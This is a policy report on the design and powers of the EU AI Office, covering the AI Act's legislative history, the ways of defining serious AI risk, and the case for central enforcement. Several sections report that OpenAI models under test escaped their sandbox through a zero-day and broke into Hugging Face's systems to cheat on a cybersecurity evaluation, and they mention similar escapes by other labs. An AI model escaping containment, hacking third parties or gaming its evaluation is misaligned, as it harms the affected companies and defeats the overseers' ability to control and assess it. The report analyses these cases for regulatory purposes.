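# A central AI Office inside the European Commission for the most serious AI risks: design options and powers

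## How the EU enforces its AI law, and where the idea of a central office came from

The European AI Office implements and enforces the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, at EU level. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has existed since early 2024. It supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models and is the secretariat of the AI Board, on which each of the 27 member states has one representative. National authorities do most of the remaining work. This arrangement grew out of an idea that circulated in Brussels in several versions from 2022 on. Under that idea, an office inside the Commission would handle the most serious cases of AI risk itself and support the bodies that coordinate the rest.

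### Who makes EU law and who enforces it

The Commission drafts EU legislation. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, each amend the draft, and both must approve the same text before it becomes law. In Parliament, MEPs called rapporteurs steer the bill and negotiate on it. In the Council, the country holding the presidency does this, and the presidency changes every six months. Once both sides have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues. The trilogues on the AI Act began on 14 June 2023 (Waem and Demircan, 2023, *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues*).

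The EU has no single way of enforcing its laws. Waem and Demircan, lawyers at DLA Piper, contrast competition law with data protection. The Commission investigates and decides competition cases above certain thresholds. In data protection, national authorities do nearly all the enforcement, and an EU-level body can bind them only in certain disputes.

The AI Act's drafters started from another tradition, product safety law, which covers products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. A manufacturer makes sure its product meets the EU's requirements, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it in every member state. Each country has one or more market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can order them withdrawn from sale.

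The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act applied this procedure to AI. An authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk evaluates it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and if the problem reaches beyond the country's borders, it also informs the Commission and the other member states. If the company does nothing, the authority provisionally bans the system from the national market. The other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified and every other authority must follow it. If someone objects, the Commission consults the country and the company, and decides within nine months of being notified of the ban whether it is justified. If it is, the ban extends to the whole EU. Otherwise, the country must lift it.

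The Commission has a role in ordinary product law, but it steps in late, as a referee. A national authority must first notice the problem and have the staff to understand it. This is usually good enough for products such as a faulty toaster. The idea of a central office arose from doubt that it would be good enough for AI. Waem and Demircan share that doubt, arguing that the more complex a field becomes, the harder it is for member states to enforce the rules. The adopted AI Act nonetheless keeps the same basic pattern for most AI products.

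### Models, systems and levels of risk

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, and much of the division of work between the Commission and national authorities depends on this distinction. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the product or service that people use, and it may run on such a model. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses a system in its own work.

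Suppose one firm trains a large language model, a second uses it to build a tool for sorting job applications, and a supermarket chain buys the tool to choose its cashiers. The first firm is the provider of a model, the second is the provider of a system, and the supermarket chain is a deployer. If the tool discriminates against women, the fault may lie in the model, in what the second firm did with it, or in how the chain uses the tool, and different authorities may be responsible for finding out.

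Systems fall into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lays out:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits nine practices outright, among them social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, is a late addition and takes effect in December 2026.
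- **High risk.** These uses can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights: safety components in transport or in surgical robots, exam scoring, credit scoring, the sorting of job applications. They are legal, but the provider has to meet a list of requirements first.
- **Limited risk.** Here the main duty is openness, for instance telling people that they are talking to a machine.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Most AI systems belong here, and the Act asks next to nothing of them.

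This ladder classifies AI systems by their use, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The Act therefore sets separate duties for providers of these models, with heavier ones for models that carry "systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. "High-risk" and "systemic risk" are separate classifications, so a system can be high-risk without posing a systemic risk.

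The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions on general-purpose models and no structure to monitor them, as the law firm CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* points out. The first plans for central enforcement were about AI systems rather than models.

### From a coordinating board to an independent office, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 left enforcement to national authorities and added a European Artificial Intelligence Board to coordinate them. The heads of the national supervisory authorities would sit on the Board, together with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own handling of personal data. The Board could only advise and assist. The Commission would chair it, convene its meetings, draw up the agenda and provide "administrative and analytical support". The draft therefore already contained the secretariat half of the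 later proposal, but it did not create an office.

The other half came a year later. In April 2022 the two lead rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, presented their draft report to the European Parliament. It contained a new chapter on enforcement at EU level, and the core of it, Article 68a, would have let the Commission open its own proceedings in any of these cases:

- an AI system appeared to infringe the Act so broadly as to amount to a "widespread infringement", a term from EU consumer law for breaches that harm people across several countries;
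- a system presented a risk that affected, or was likely to affect, at least 45 million people in the EU;
- a system was suspect in two or more member states and their authorities had done nothing.

The Commission could have acted on the Board's recommendation or on its own initiative. Once it did, the national authority would have had to hand over its file and could no longer have investigated the company or taken measures against it, except at the Commission's request. The Commission's inspectors could have entered premises unannounced, reverse-engineered systems and demanded source code, and the Commission could then have restricted or banned the system.

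Benifei and Tudorache modelled the mechanism on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which also uses 45 million users as its threshold for a very large platform. They wanted to avoid enforcement problems seen "in other governance setups". They did not name these setups, but they were probably thinking of data protection. Their draft is inconsistent, as the explanatory statement refers to inaction in three or more countries and the article itself to inaction in two.

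The same report proposed a milder remedy for ordinary cross-border disputes. The authority of the country where the company was established would take the lead, and if authorities seriously disagreed, the Board would issue a non-binding recommendation within three months.

By November 2022 the rapporteurs had gone further. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*, which relays reporting by the news site Euractiv, describes a plan to replace the Board with an AI Office that would have its own legal personality, funding and staff. The office would be independent but accountable to Parliament and the Council. If authorities severely disagreed, it would make a binding decision within three months on who was competent to enforce the law. IAPP's *MEPs pitch enforcement changes to proposed AI Act* (2022) summarises another set of amendments, which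 added unannounced on-site checks and joint investigations of large-scale incidents.

This was nearly a decentralised agency, the EU's term for a body with its own legal personality, management and budget, separate from the Commission. Conservative MEPs had already resisted that idea because of its cost. By late February 2023, according to Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, the rapporteurs had "significantly downsized" the Office, possibly to address concerns about resources. Extreme cases went back to the Commission, which would consult the authorities involved and issue a binding decision if they disagreed about a system that broke the rules and posed significant risks. If a system followed the rules but still posed a severe risk, the AI Office would take on that role instead. Bertuzzi attributed this inconsistency to the political bargaining.

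Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Under this text, the AI Office would be an "independent body of the Union" with legal personality and a seat in Brussels. An executive director would run its secretariat. Each national supervisory authority would have one vote on its management board. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights would be non-voting members.

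The Office was more independent than the central body in earlier drafts, but it had less control over serious cases and little power over companies. It could only mediate disputes between authorities, and the binding decision of November 2022 was gone. Crossing the 45-million threshold now led only to a joint investigation, which the Office would coordinate while national authorities kept the powers of investigation. The April 2022 clause that let the Commission take a case away from them was also gone. The Office was to monitor foundation models (Parliament's name for roughly what the law now calls general-purpose models), hold regular talks with their developers and keep track of unusually large training runs, but it could not fine anybody.

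The Council, which had settled its position in December 2022, wanted even less. It kept the Commission's name for the Board but changed its membership to one representative per member state, with the data protection supervisor as an observer. Waem and Demircan read the result as a mere venue for consultation between governments. They also observe that none of the three institutions wanted the EU itself to enforce the AI Act. They quote Tudorache's complaint that "no Member State alone" could properly handle the big companies. Parliament's text offered only a partial solution to this problem, and the Council's offered none.

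### The compromise of late 2023

General-purpose models broke the deadlock because no enforcement system yet existed for them. National market surveillance authorities had a claim to supervise AI products, but no comparable claim over the handful of very large models, most of them American, that those products were beginning to run on.

Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed on 7 November 2023 that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The Commission could also require access to the model. Two weeks later, MEPs discussed a compromise with two bodies instead of one. According to IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023), an AI Office would oversee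 enforcement while the member states carried out its tasks, and an AI Board would ensure consistency.

The presidency then set out its full design in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 28 November to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. The presidency reasoned that if the governments accepted rules for general-purpose models, those rules would need "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement", while the "well-functioning" national system could stay as it was for AI systems. The Commission would have exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the model rules and would entrust this work to an AI Office. A national authority that needed help with a case of its own could ask the Commission to use those powers.

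The Office was to be "hosted within the Commission", on the ground that this made the most effective use of resources. This met the old objection to the cost of an agency and avoided creating a body that would answer to Parliament. The Office would provide the secretariat for the Board, convene its meetings at the chair's request and prepare the agenda. The chair would pass to a member state, and the Commission would attend without a vote. The Office would also support joint investigations by national authorities and receive alerts from a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the Commission. The note contains nearly every element of today's arrangement, though some are unfinished. The drafters wrote "[Commission/AI Office]" through most of the governance chapter, evidently because they had not decided how far the Office should appear as a separate actor, and they left the size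 of the fines as "[X]%".

The note also changed which cases counted as "serious". In 2022, Benifei and Tudorache had judged whether a case was European by how many people and countries it affected and whether authorities had failed to act. The Spanish presidency instead based the distinction on the technology. A model would be presumed highly capable if its training had taken more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a measure of the total computation used), and presumed to have a significant impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The adopted Act set the computing threshold at 10^25. Dangerous systems that weren't built on a powerful model remained a national matter, however many people they harmed.

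Governments were split over the rules for models. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct to binding rules and wanted no sanctions at first. The first session of the final trilogue lasted 22 hours, on 6 and 7 December. The compromise from that session was closer to a Commission proposal that lay between the three countries' position and the Spanish presidency's, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the whole Act on 8 December. The adopted text follows the presidency's outline on governance: exclusive powers for the Commission over general-purpose models, an AI Office to exercise them, and a Board of member states with the Office as its secretariat.

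### A proposal without a single author

No single document or person seems to have first proposed a Commission office that would handle especially serious cases and also serve as a secretariat. In 2021 the Commission reserved for itself the role of supporting the Board. In April 2022 Benifei and Tudorache proposed sending the most serious cases to the Commission as a whole, not to a special office. The name came from the AI Office they proposed in November 2022, which was outside the Commission. The Spanish presidency's note of November 2023 combined these elements and is the closest match, but it differs substantially because it singled out a class of models rather than the most serious cases of every kind.

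Others also called for central enforcement in these years. *The case for an EU AI Agency*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, argued for a full agency. The association had earlier gathered support from 60 companies and business associations for an open letter calling for a wider mandate for the Board. The phrase "central AI office" is best taken to cover a range of proposals. They share the premise that national authorities cannot handle everything, but differ on which cases should move to a central body and where that body should sit.

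### The Decision of January 2024 and the timetable

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the Office "as a matter of urgency". It took effect on 21 February, a little over five months before the Act did. One of its stated purposes was to lay the foundations for what the Commission called "a single governance system for AI in the Union".

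The AI Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission department for digital policy, and works under that department's annual management plan. It is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules. Its officials were to come from staff already in the department or redeployed within it, and the existing Digital Europe programme was to fund contract staff and operations. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* quotes the French economy ministry as calling the Office "a service and not an agency". France still offered to host all or part of it.

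The Decision gives the Office much broader tasks than dealing with serious cases. The Office develops tests for the capabilities of general-purpose models, watches for unforeseen risks, investigates possible infringements and helps to prepare decisions, which the Commission itself takes. It runs the secretariat of the AI Board and its subgroups, and gives administrative support to the scientific panel and to an advisory forum of companies, researchers and civil society. Besides helping to enforce the law, it is also supposed to promote the use of AI and the competitiveness of the EU's economy. The Decision was meant to leave the powers of national authorities over AI systems unchanged.

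The Commission presented the Office to the public on 29 May 2024 with five units, one of them for safety and systemic risks, in a reorganisation that took effect on 16 June, as Stieffatre, in *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*, reported. The main dates before and after, several of them from Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted LIBRE and IMCO's position on AI Act*, are these:

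- **21 April 2021:** the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopts its position.
- **8 December 2023:** Parliament and the Council reach a political agreement.
- **21 February 2024:** the Decision establishing the AI Office takes effect.
- **13 March and 21 May 2024:** Parliament and then the Council approve the Act.
- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force, with most of its rules still to apply.
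- **2 February 2025:** the first eight prohibitions apply.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties of providers of general-purpose models and the chapter on governance apply.
- **27 July 2026:** Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, enters into force and amends the Act.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission, through the AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

Most of the high-risk rules, which national authorities enforce, were originally due to apply from the last of these dates as well. The AI Omnibus, on which the Council presidency and Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, postponed them. Rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists by field, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than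 planned. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of certain AI systems that national authorities had previously been responsible for. For well over a year, the AI Office can therefore enforce its main rules while the national authorities' rules, apart from the prohibitions and the transparency duties, do not yet apply.

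## What makes a case serious enough for a central authority

The proposals of 2022 and 2023 all reserved some work for an EU-level body, but they disagreed about which cases were serious enough. Benifei and Tudorache used the number of people and countries affected, while the Spanish presidency used computing power. A case can be serious by one measure and minor by another, so the choice of measure largely determines what work a central office does. The adopted AI Act uses several measures, each with different consequences.

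### Six possible tests

The most obvious test, the severity of the harm, catches disasters that hurt a few people very badly in one place. But it is a poor guide to which companies an authority should supervise beforehand, because harm usually becomes clear only after it has happened. Much severe harm is also local. If faulty diagnostic software kills a patient in Porto, a Portuguese inspector who can visit the hospital and read the files is probably better placed than an official in Brussels.

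Counting the people affected is easier, at least where companies know how many users they have. It also captures small harms that add up but that no single victim would bother to report. The 2022 draft set the threshold at 45 million people, about a tenth of the EU's population. A system that wronged every resident of Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal would not have met it. Counting users also misses tools that have few users but could harm many people, such as one that a handful of attackers use against a power grid.

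Whether a risk spreads across borders is the test closest to the EU's usual reason for acting, which is that member states cannot solve a problem separately. It works well when 27 authorities each see a small part of the same pattern. But software crosses borders by default, so the test covers many trivial cases. It also misses grave cases that stay within one country.

An authority can apply a capability test before anyone is harmed. If a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, its developer already deserves attention. But capability is hard to measure, and people also do a lot of damage with mediocre technology.

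A test based on the provider's size or identity is simpler still. Everyone knows in advance who supervises whom, and a large company cannot pick the weakest national regulator. Tudorache had this problem in mind when he worried about member states facing the big companies alone. But the test misses dangerous products made by small firms and covers harmless ones made by large firms.

Failure by a national authority differs from the other five criteria because it concerns the regulator, not the AI. It could allow the AI Office to take up a neglected case of any kind, but only after the national authority has failed. Somebody also has to establish that failure, which means a dispute with a government, and an authority may be slow simply because the case is difficult.

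### Systemic risk and serious incidents

The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights, public health and security, people's safety or society at large. The effects must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples: models that escape human control, cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical,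 biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

This definition depends on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard is therefore relative. Read literally, it no longer covers a model that led the field two years ago once better ones appear, even though that model is as useful to an attacker as it ever was.

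A serious incident, by contrast, is something that has already happened. Article 3 covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "serious and irreversible disruption" to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights";
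- serious harm to property or to the environment.

Seriousness depends on how severe the harm is rather than how many people it affects, so one death is enough. DLA Piper (2025) describes many of the terms as undefined or vague, and industry has criticised this vagueness. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to clarify the terms.

Whether a serious incident is reported to the AI Office depends on the kind of product involved, so two equally severe incidents can go to different authorities. Under Article 73, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains, providers of high-risk systems report to national market surveillance authorities. Under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate",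 to national authorities.

The Act also still defines a "widespread infringement", one of the triggers in the April 2022 draft. The term covers a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests in at least two member states besides the one where the breach began or the company is based. It also covers a breach by the same operator in at least three member states at the same time. The term's main effect in the adopted Act is to give the provider of a high-risk system two days to tell the national authority, instead of the usual fifteen.

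### Serious risk in several countries, and the qualified alert

Article 74(11) concerns high-risk systems that present a serious risk across two or more member states. The term "serious risk" comes from the EU's general law on market surveillance, where it roughly means that the likelihood and severity of harm together call for rapid intervention, even if the effects are not immediate and no accident has occurred. This is the nearest the Act comes to the original idea of a grave cross-border case, but the provision does not transfer such cases. Instead, national authorities and the Commission may propose joint activities, including joint investigations, which the AI Office helps to coordinate.

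Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a general-purpose model, if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. After informing the AI Board, the Commission can then choose whether to use its powers to assess the matter, including by evaluating the model.

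The first ground covers any general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk at EU level, even if it is not among the most advanced. The panel can therefore raise a case because of what a model might do rather than how its developer trained it. Of all the triggers in the Act, this comes closest to a judgement of how serious a risk is. However, the panel has no basis for alerting the Office about a dangerous system that runs on something simpler than a general-purpose model.

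### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Article 51 classes a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should establish with suitable tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The annex also keeps the Spanish presidency's figure of 10,000 registered business users as the threshold for presuming that a model has a high impact on the market.

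Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. For an ordinary language model, by a common rule of thumb, this total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

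The threshold appears to be unchanged. The AI Omnibus dealt mainly with AI systems, and the Commission does not seem to have used its own power to change the threshold by delegated act. Parliament and the Council can block this kind of secondary legislation but do not have to negotiate it line by line. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold.

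Better algorithms are the bigger difficulty, since the threshold measures training computation rather than capability. If developers learn to produce the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 10^25 operations will need only 10^24, and the presumption will no longer apply to it. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer when it answers, and neither adds to the training total.

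The threshold probably still catches the largest developers' leading models, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to make better models as well as cheaper ones. But the margin by which these models exceed it shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Among less advanced models, the threshold is already a poor guide, since an old, inefficient model can exceed it while a newer, more capable one falls below. Lowering it would bring in more of the efficient models, along with many that pose no unusual danger. The better remedy is for the Commission to designate models based on their capabilities, but this requires evaluators and a separate decision for each model, whereas the threshold applies automatically.

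### Sorting by type of product

None of these terms serves as a general test for sending the most serious cases to a central authority. The Commission supervises all general-purpose models, whether or not they pose systemic risk. Article 75 adds certain AI systems, largely according to who provides them. Everything else starts with a national authority and normally stays there. The seriousness of an event affects who must report it, how quickly, and whether authorities might work together, but it seldom determines which authority is in charge.

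Three cases show how much this differs from the ordinary meaning of "serious". In the first, a small firm's hiring tool wrongly rejects thousands of applicants in one country. In the second, fraudsters across the EU use a language model trained with a hundredth of the threshold computation to write convincing scam messages in every official language. In the third, which is a real case from July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

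| Test | Hiring tool | Modest model | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Serious for each applicant | Savings lost, sometimes all of them | An intrusion into a company's live systems |
| People affected | Thousands | Possibly millions | Customers, including some in the EU |
| Spread across borders | None | Most member states | A US company with operations worldwide |
| Capability of the model | Low | Moderate | Among the highest |
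| Provider | Small | Could be anyone | One of the largest |
| Failure of a national authority | Possible | Possible | Does not arise, as models are the Commission's job |

The hiring tool would remain a matter for the national authority. Recruitment is a listed high-risk use, but its duties start only in December 2027, according to ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology firms. From then on, rejections that broke EU discrimination law could count as a serious incident, which the firm would report to its national authority. Rejections that were bad decisions but did not break that law might not count. If the authority did nothing, the Act has no procedure for the Commission to take over. The 2022 draft would not have helped either, because its clause on inaction applied only when a suspect system was present in at least two member states. This outcome is defensible because the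 victims, the employers, the firm and the courts are all in one country.

The treatment of the modest model is harder to defend. The model affects more people in more countries than the hiring tool, but its provider answers to the AI Office only for ordinary duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. Because the model is far from the most advanced, the scams are not a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and the provider has no duty to assess or reduce systemic risk. The scam operation is not a listed high-risk use either, so the provision on joint investigations doesn't apply. The Commission could still designate the model, perhaps on the basis of its reach, or the scientific panel could issue a qualified alert. Either step would require someone to decide that a mediocre model justifies the effort. Most of the work of stopping the scams would fall to the police and consumer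 authorities, and it is not obvious that an AI regulator could do it better.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the third case, by contrast, the publicly known damage is limited but the technology is at the frontier. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, got out of a secure test environment. They reached the internet through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about, and then hacked into the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service. Stan writes that the purpose was to cheat on the evaluation the models were taking, an internal test of their cybersecurity skills.

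According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), experts saw two dangers in the episode: loss of control over advanced systems and the use of models for cyberattacks. Both are on the Commission's list of systemic risks. The episode was not an isolated case. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026), and Google made a similar disclosure about Gemini in September.

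The incident fits the term "serious incident" less closely. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models may not legally count as critical infrastructure. The strongest grounds for calling it a serious incident are serious harm to property and a breach of data protection duties, and both depend on what the models damaged or took. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, nevertheless conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. They add that future incidents of this kind may not be.

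### Does the Act cover models under test?

The doubt comes from Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. A separate exemption covers AI built solely for scientific research, but it is of little use to a company that plans to sell its models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang that places the Hugging Face breach in a murky area for this reason.

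Other definitions reinforce the exemption. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying, explains them. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. These definitions suggest that an unreleased model is not a general-purpose model in the Act's sense and that its developer is not yet a provider. On that reading, even the scientific panel would have nothing to issue an alert about.

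The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules. OpenAI planned a test inside a closed environment, but the models left it and one ended up attacking a real company. Calling that a real-world test after the fact would stretch the definition a good deal.

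The Commission has instead based its argument on a model's effects. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an official told Euronews the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market, and considered that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

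Scannell's reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) better. The exemption depends on what the company was doing and when, and no clause ends it once somebody outside the company is hurt. The Commission's reading makes more sense given the Act's purpose, because a law against loss of control would make little sense if it stopped applying when control was lost. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, interviewed in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, finds no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment of release, and compares it with the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. With AI, the question would be whether it is enough that the company did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

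*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the difficulty to the Act's design. The Act tacitly assumes that a boundary can be drawn around a model at deployment, that the model's risks then stay fairly stable, and that providers and deployers have clear roles. Software that acts on its own makes all three assumptions less reliable, and the Hugging Face models had crossed the boundary before any deployment.

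The Commission's second argument is probably stronger. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Parts of the Act support this. A provider may have to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. Providers should also evaluate these models before first placing them on the market, according to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. Such duties would make little sense if the law did not cover any of the period before release.

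The lifecycle argument works best, though, for a model that the company intends to release in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises Farrell's analysis of Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, as finding that the AI Office has a legal basis for some oversight if Anthropic plans to deploy the model on the EU market. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, would ultimately have to reconcile the early duties with the flat exclusion in Article 2(8).

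The exemption also depends on dates, because it covers only activity before a model's release. According to Euronews, the incidents took place before the models involved were on the EU market. If one of them was already on sale, the exemption would be much weaker for that model. This is worth checking because Stan describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship, although a company can have a flagship model that it hasn't released yet.

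The Commission is acting as though the Act applies. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May, when models under test interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The effects argument depends on the answer to the second question. None of this settles whether the Act legally applies. A company may report an incident out of caution, and under the Commission's template for such reports, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

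The hardest case is a model that its developer never intends to release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are out of scope. A recital gives this some support, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to build its commercial ones might not meet those conditions. If it used the model only for experiments, the lifecycle argument would lack the planned release it depends on. If that model then broke into a European company's systems, the Commission would be left with the argument from effects, which has the least support in the text.

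## The arguments for and against handling serious cases centrally

Whatever the AI Act's exact scope, some authority has to deal with cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. Supporters of central enforcement rarely set out their whole argument in one place, but most of them rely on some version of this one:

1. The gravest risks from AI cross borders and come from a small number of companies.
2. The expertise to test the most capable models is too scarce to build 27 times.
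3. When 27 national authorities enforce the same law, they do so unevenly.
4. Therefore, one body should handle the gravest cases.

Some of the premises are stronger than others. They also apply much better to some serious cases than to others, which weakens a conclusion that covers all serious cases.

### Few companies, many countries

The claim about borders is clearly right for the most capable models. A provider usually offers the same model across the EU, so a dangerous flaw in it is present in every member state, and withdrawing the model in one country alone would achieve little. According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, in charge of digital policy at the Commission, warned in November 2026 that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur.

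There are also few companies to supervise. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary rulebook that helps providers comply with the Act. Of these five, only the French company Mistral is European. Several of the American companies run their EU business from Ireland. If the country where each company has its EU base were in charge, the Irish authority would get much of the work and the French authority most of the rest.

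But some of the gravest harm happens within one country and involves no large technology company. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm that took nationality into account. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned in January 2021. An official in Brussels would have had to learn Dutch benefits law before understanding what had gone wrong. On the other hand, the offender was the state itself, and an outsider might have been less deferential. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority, but only after the damage was done.

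So the premise holds for frontier models (the most capable of their time) and for products that a few companies sell across Europe, but not for serious cases in general.

### Scarce expertise

Testing a frontier model is specialised work. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, evaluators build a realistic computer network for it to attack, give it suitable tools and try to get around its safeguards. If the attack fails, they have to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the test was badly designed. This takes experienced security researchers, and the equivalent test for dangerous pathogens takes biologists. AI companies want to hire the same people and can pay them more.

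Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk as small, and the pool of independent evaluators who could help it as "thinner still". According to Stan, the unit had 36 staff in July 2026, enough for one or two people in each member state. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, which would still be only about six per country.

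Cost is another argument for handling serious cases centrally. A test of a model costs about the same whether one country uses the result or all of them do. If national authorities had to do the testing, the first to act would pay for it and the other 26 would benefit, so each would have a reason to wait. The same argument doesn't apply to hospital inspections, because each country has its own hospitals to inspect.

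This is the best argument for centralisation, but it only supports central testing. A shared laboratory could test models and leave the decisions to national authorities. The AI Act has elements of this. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) notes that the scientific panel can support national authorities at their request, and the Act as adopted in 2024 also provided for EU testing facilities to advise them. The argument for central decisions also assumes that the right decision about a model is normally the same everywhere. That is plausible for a model that helps attackers break into power grids. Having 27 authorities interpret the same test report separately would take longer and might produce contradictory orders.

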